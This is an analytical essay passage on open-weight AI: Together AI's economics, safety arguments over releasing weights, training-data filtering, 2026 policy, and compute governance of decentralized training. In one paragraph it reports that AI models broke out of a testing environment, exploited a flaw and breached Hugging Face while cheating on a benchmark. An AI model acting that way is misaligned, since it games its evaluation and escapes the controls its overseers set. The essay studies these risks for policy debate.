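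Zhang said in 2024 that shared clusters such as Hessian AI's had made GPUs easier for researchers to get. This also suggests less need for decentralized training, because a researcher who borrows time on such a cluster gets fast connections along with the GPUs and doesn't need to train over the internet.

Renting compute lets more groups build models. Prakash said that customers were working on more than 20 large model builds on Together's platform, and that training used more of its capacity than inference. He expected the industry to sell 4 to 5 million GPUs that year. He estimated that this would supply 4,000 to 8,000 companies with 512 to 1,000 GPUs each, which he called "in some ways a very small number". Thousands of companies training models would still be far more competition than the "small number of corporations" he had warned about, though most of them couldn't train a frontier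 model with a thousand GPUs.

### Who gains from cheaper models

Cheaper training also helps large companies, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. DiLoCo came from one of the largest AI developers, and Epoch AI has outlined how a company could train one model across a dozen enormous sites using a total of 10 gigawatts. If everyone's costs fall, small groups can build better models without getting any closer to the leaders.

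Together AI now relies more on a different economic argument, about the cost of using models. In announcing the 2026 funding, a co-founder still wrote that AI should not be "controlled by a handful of companies", but the post is mostly about inference. The co-founder wrote that open-weight models have "closed the quality gap" and that companies building with them routinely pay 6 to 20 times less for equal or better performance. A year earlier, a Together AI employee had conceded in *The Frontier is Open* that closed models still led in reasoning and in handling images and sound.

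Open models have narrowed the gap with the big American laboratories' systems, and The Star reported in 2026 that those from China were nearly as powerful. For many jobs a slightly weaker model at a much lower price is a good deal, and customers who switch to Together probably have such jobs. Together profits when people believe that open models are equal in general, but its customers' savings don't show that they are.

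Open models also depend on a few suppliers. The co-founder named five families of open models that had caught up: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM, all made by Chinese companies, and Nvidia's Nemotron. Nvidia is also an investor in Together and sells it GPUs. When Prakash told Latent Space that Together picks whichever hardware gives the best value, all three chips he mentioned were Nvidia's. A customer who leaves OpenAI for an open model on Together still relies on a powerful supplier, Nvidia.

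In Together's defence, hosting many models does increase competition among the companies that run them. Only the developer of a closed model decides who may offer it and at what price. But any company with enough GPUs can run an open-weight model, subject to its licence, so hosts have to compete on price and speed. In *The Frontier is Open*, the employee credited Llama 3 with cutting industry prices by 80%, and argued that customers can keep a model they like while changing the company that runs it. Together's closed inference software may make it faster than its rivals, but its unhappy customers can also move to another host and use the same weights.

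This competition can happen without Together training anything or anyone pooling computers over the internet, but it depends on someone continuing to publish good models. Meta, for example, can't take back the copies of Llama 3 that people have already downloaded, so hosts can keep competing to run it. But only Meta can decide whether to publish its next model.

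## Safety arguments for restricting open weights, and Together's answer

Meta can't recall Llama 3, so hosts can keep competing to run it. For the same reason, a developer who finds a dangerous ability after releasing an open model can do little about it, so some people want to keep the most capable models closed. Prakash and Together have replied to this argument, but Zhang doesn't appear to have addressed it in public.

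Zhang made no argument about restricting weights on safety grounds in the Latent Space interview. Meta (2023) published a statement of support for its open approach that July, which Prakash signed but Zhang did not. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published later that year, argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. None of Together's four founders is among the first 82 of its 1,821 signatories. Together AI signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories, but a company's signature is weak evidence of its chief technology officer's views. There is also no known submission by Zhang to a government.

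### Prakash's answer to TechCrunch

When Together released OpenChatKit in March 2023, Prakash told TechCrunch why the company thought an open chatbot was worth the risk. Prakash argued that people can misuse closed systems too, and that outsiders who can audit an open model will find and fix its faults. On this view, secrecy provides poor security, and the greater danger is a few firms holding power that nobody else can audit.

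The reporter disputed this in the same article, and argued that developers could leave out the moderation filter that came with OpenChatKit. Licence terms don't stop people who intend harm, the reporter added, and people had quickly abused Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released the year before. The article seems to contain the only published rebuttal of Together's safety argument. The other critics discussed below write about open weights in general, and none seems to have answered Zhang by name.

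The filter was a separate 6-billion-parameter model that ran alongside the chatbot. It sorted messages into five classes, from "casual" to "needs intervention", and blocked only the last. Together AI's *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B v1* labels "I want to call in sick" as casual and a complaint about hating one's job as possibly needing caution. It gives the most serious label to a speaker who says "we should do something about these people" in a conversation that mentions Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, and the filter then replaces the chatbot's answer with a refusal. Together AI warned that the filter would miss some harmful messages and flag some harmless ones.

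The company offered it as a baseline for others to adapt, and its instructions for fine-tuning included the reminder "Don't forget the moderation model!" Together AI could do little more than remind people, because anyone who downloads OpenChatKit can run the chatbot without the filter. The operator of a closed chatbot runs the filter on its own servers, where users can't remove it. OpenChatKit's Apache 2.0 licence also doesn't forbid harmful uses. The reporter was right about the filter, though the chatbot was too weak to be very dangerous. Together itself said the chatbot wasn't good at writing code and sometimes made up facts.

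### What a closed developer can still do

There is good recent evidence that closed systems can cause harm. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI models had broken out of a testing environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The open letter that Together signed the same month repeats Prakash's point that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

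However, a closed developer can cut off an abusive customer, watch for suspicious requests, or replace a faulty model for everyone at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument in a reply to the letter, writing that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. The letter concedes much of this, stating that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Prakash's first point is therefore a good reason to oversee closed models, but it doesn't show that open ones are as safe.

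The lack of monitoring is also part of what Together sells. Prakash told SiliconANGLE in July 2026 that customers can run open models in whatever computing environment they choose, without sharing data with a company that trains models. This privacy is useful to a hospital with confidential records, but also to someone writing malware. Companies that host open models provide a partial check on misuse. Together, which Prakash said was processing over 400 trillion tokens a month, can refuse to serve a customer it catches doing harm, but that customer can download the same weights and run them on other machines.

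### Why auditing weights is harder than auditing code

Prakash's points about auditing and secrecy come from open-source software, where they have held up well. Withers (2024) told the US Commerce Department in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that open-weight models bring only some of the benefits of open-source software. Anyone who reads Together's code for filtering RedPajama can see that the comment about bullet points contradicts the line below it, and can correct it in a minute. But nobody can read billions of weights that way, or point to the one that makes a model give dangerous advice.

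Researchers mostly have to find a model's faults by testing its behaviour and fix them with further training, which may change other behaviour too. The fix reaches only the people who download the new version. Most chatbot users might want the safer version, but someone who plans to misuse the model will keep the old one.

Still, outsiders can learn more from a model's weights than from a chat window. They can examine the calculations inside the model, retrain it to see what it might do without its safeguards, and repeat a test later on the same version. Stephen Casper, who researches safeguards for open-weight models, argues in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that developers already have some methods to reduce the risks meaningfully.

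The argument against secrecy is weaker. Security engineers have long held that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. This is a good reason to publish the design of a lock or a cipher, but the safeguards trained into an open model have no key. Anyone with the weights and some computing power can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Prakash's argument works better as a warning about theft. If someone steals and publishes a closed model, its developer can't recall the copies either, and may not have prepared for that.

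### How much harm openness adds

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that developers might soon build some models too dangerous to release openly. It suggested other ways to get many of the benefits of open release, such as releasing a model in stages, giving selected researchers access, and involving the public in decisions about AI.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), co-written by Together co-founder Percy Liang, responds to this kind of concern. It proposes judging openness by its marginal risk, which Stanford HAI (2024) defined for the US government as the extent to which open models increase risk "relative to closed foundation models or preexisting technologies like search engines". An analyst using this method starts with a specific threat, assesses how serious it already is and how well existing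 defences work, then looks for evidence that open models make it worse and considers whether the defences could adapt.

A criminal could do a lot of harm by using an open model to write fraudulent emails. But the criminal could also write them by hand or with a closed model, and spam filters would catch many of them either way. Restricting the open model's weights might prevent very little of the harm.

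Kapoor and colleagues concluded, however, that open image generators did add substantial risk in the case of fake sexual images of real people, because they made such images much easier to produce and the defences were poor. Stable Diffusion was the main generator of this kind. The TechCrunch reporter's example therefore meets a test for added risk that one of Together's founders helped to design.

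The answer can also change quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. Two years later, AI models found and exploited such a flaw to break into Hugging Face. The low estimate from 2024 is no longer very reassuring, though the break-in doesn't show that open models would have made things worse, since defenders can use them too.

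Marginal risk also depends on what a new model is compared with. If each open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, a regulator who compares the two might approve every release in a long series, including a final model that the regulator might have rejected if it had come first. Comparing each model with a world that has no open models of similar ability would avoid this problem, but is much harder.

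Biology is the hardest case because an attack could be so destructive. A speaker in a discussion published by the investment firm a16z argued that a model might only provide information faster than other sources, and that regulators should perhaps focus on later steps, such as manufacturing a weapon. Amodei is less confident that this would be enough, and worried in the reply to the letter that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

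### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Since developers lose control of a model at release, they have to put any lasting safeguards into the weights beforehand. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological weapons out of the data for models with about 7 billion parameters. The models did worse on questions about that subject but not on unrelated ones. They also largely resisted being taught the missing material, even after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a question.

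Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models that Together's co-founder praised in 2026, has tried something similar with hacking. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

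One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can find and repair a flaw in software already has much of the ability needed to exploit one. Filtering may work better for biology, because an attacker needs specialized facts that most users never ask about. Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can now try to train the model on what the company left out.

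The Kimi result is modest evidence for both sides. It shows that an open-weight developer can reduce a dangerous ability before release, and that the reduction may be much smaller than the improvement from one version to the next. Zhang's argument for open data is also relevant, because outsiders can properly check this kind of filtering only if they can see the data, although people could also use a list of the removed documents to work out what to put back.

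### Whether concentrated power is the greater risk

Prakash's last point doesn't depend on open models being harmless. If a few companies control the most important technology of the time and nobody can inspect it, the damage could be worse than anything criminals do with open weights. The letter that Together signed warns of "a small number of single points of failure". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral on restrictions, describes open weights as the only way for users to truly own an AI, since companies can change closed models or withdraw access to them.

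But a government could require closed developers to give independent auditors full access to their models, which would make the companies' power easier to check without giving everyone the weights. Publishing the weights spreads control over how people use a model more than it spreads the ability to build the next one because, as the essay points out, people with an open model can't use it to become a frontier laboratory.

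Amodei's main fear about power is that an authoritarian state could build the strongest AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people, whether or not it publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Open models elsewhere might help the state's opponents a little, but they wouldn't make that model easier to audit.

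How these dangers compare depends on what the model can do. Prakash's argument was easy to accept for OpenChatKit, because the possible harm was small and the chatbot gave researchers something to study. It is much harder to accept for a model that could help a small group start a pandemic. Prakash didn't update the safety argument for such models in his 2026 interview with SiliconANGLE.

### Policy in 2026

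Official assessments have generally not recommended a ban. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, recognized that open weights benefit research and people with fewer resources. It also warned that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that developers can't recall the models.

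The dispute became more urgent in the summer of 2026. The White House adviser David Sacks had championed open-weight AI, but other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and there were reports that the government might ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter Together signed urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Anthropic did not sign it and published Amodei's reply three days later.

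Amodei also opposed a ban, writing that it would do nothing about misuse because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for biological, cyber and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The letter also supports rigorous testing but calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is where the two sides differ most. A government that waits until an open-weight model has caused serious harm can't recall that model, though it can restrict the next release.

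Astral Codex Ten's essay nevertheless defends waiting. It estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. It also predicts that the first AI-assisted attacks will be fairly small and that governments will react strongly to them. The plan's main weakness, which the essay acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is rare, and AI could improve so quickly that a catastrophic attack becomes possible before anyone attempts a small one. Testing models before release would not depend on a small attack coming first, though a poor test could also miss the danger.

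### Scattered training and compute governance

Four days after the letter on open weights, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published another, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One candidate is compute governance, in which governments track or limit access to large amounts of computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach is appealing because only a few companies make the necessary chips, officials can count the chips, and large data centres are hard to hide.

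Decentralized training could weaken this kind of oversight. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, for example, but defined a cluster as machines in one data centre joined by links faster than 100 Gbps. About 100,000 H100 GPUs would reach that speed. A company that put 60,000 in each of three cities could have trained one model on all of them without having to report any of the clusters. Zhang and his co-authors developed methods meant to make such arrangements practical. Yuan and colleagues hoped that their work would lead to training on "desktops, laptops, or even mobile devices", which governments would find even harder to track.

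A second rule in the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the machines were. The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and such a model loses the Act's exemptions for open-source developers. Rules like these can cover decentralized training, but they depend on someone reporting the total number of operations.

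So far, the largest public training runs over the internet have been well below these limits. Covenant-72B's training compute was roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, such runs would reach the EU's threshold in about a year, if their organizers could gather enough machines. In the near term, a large company with several data centres is much better placed than those organizers to exploit a rule about single clusters.

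Training runs spread across many sites aren't necessarily secret, either. Covenant-72B's developers trained it in public, and governments could trace the B200 GPUs it needed through their manufacturer and sellers. The consumer GPUs Pluralis used would be far harder to trace, but its model was much smaller. A group that wanted to hide could recruit privately and encrypt its traffic, and compression would make that traffic less conspicuous.

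Decentralized training can also remove the choice of whether to release a model. Each participant in Covenant-72B's run trained a full copy, so a regulator who wanted to keep the weights private would have needed the cooperation of everyone with a copy. Pluralis's method instead gives each machine only some of the layers, so it can train a model that no single participant can copy.
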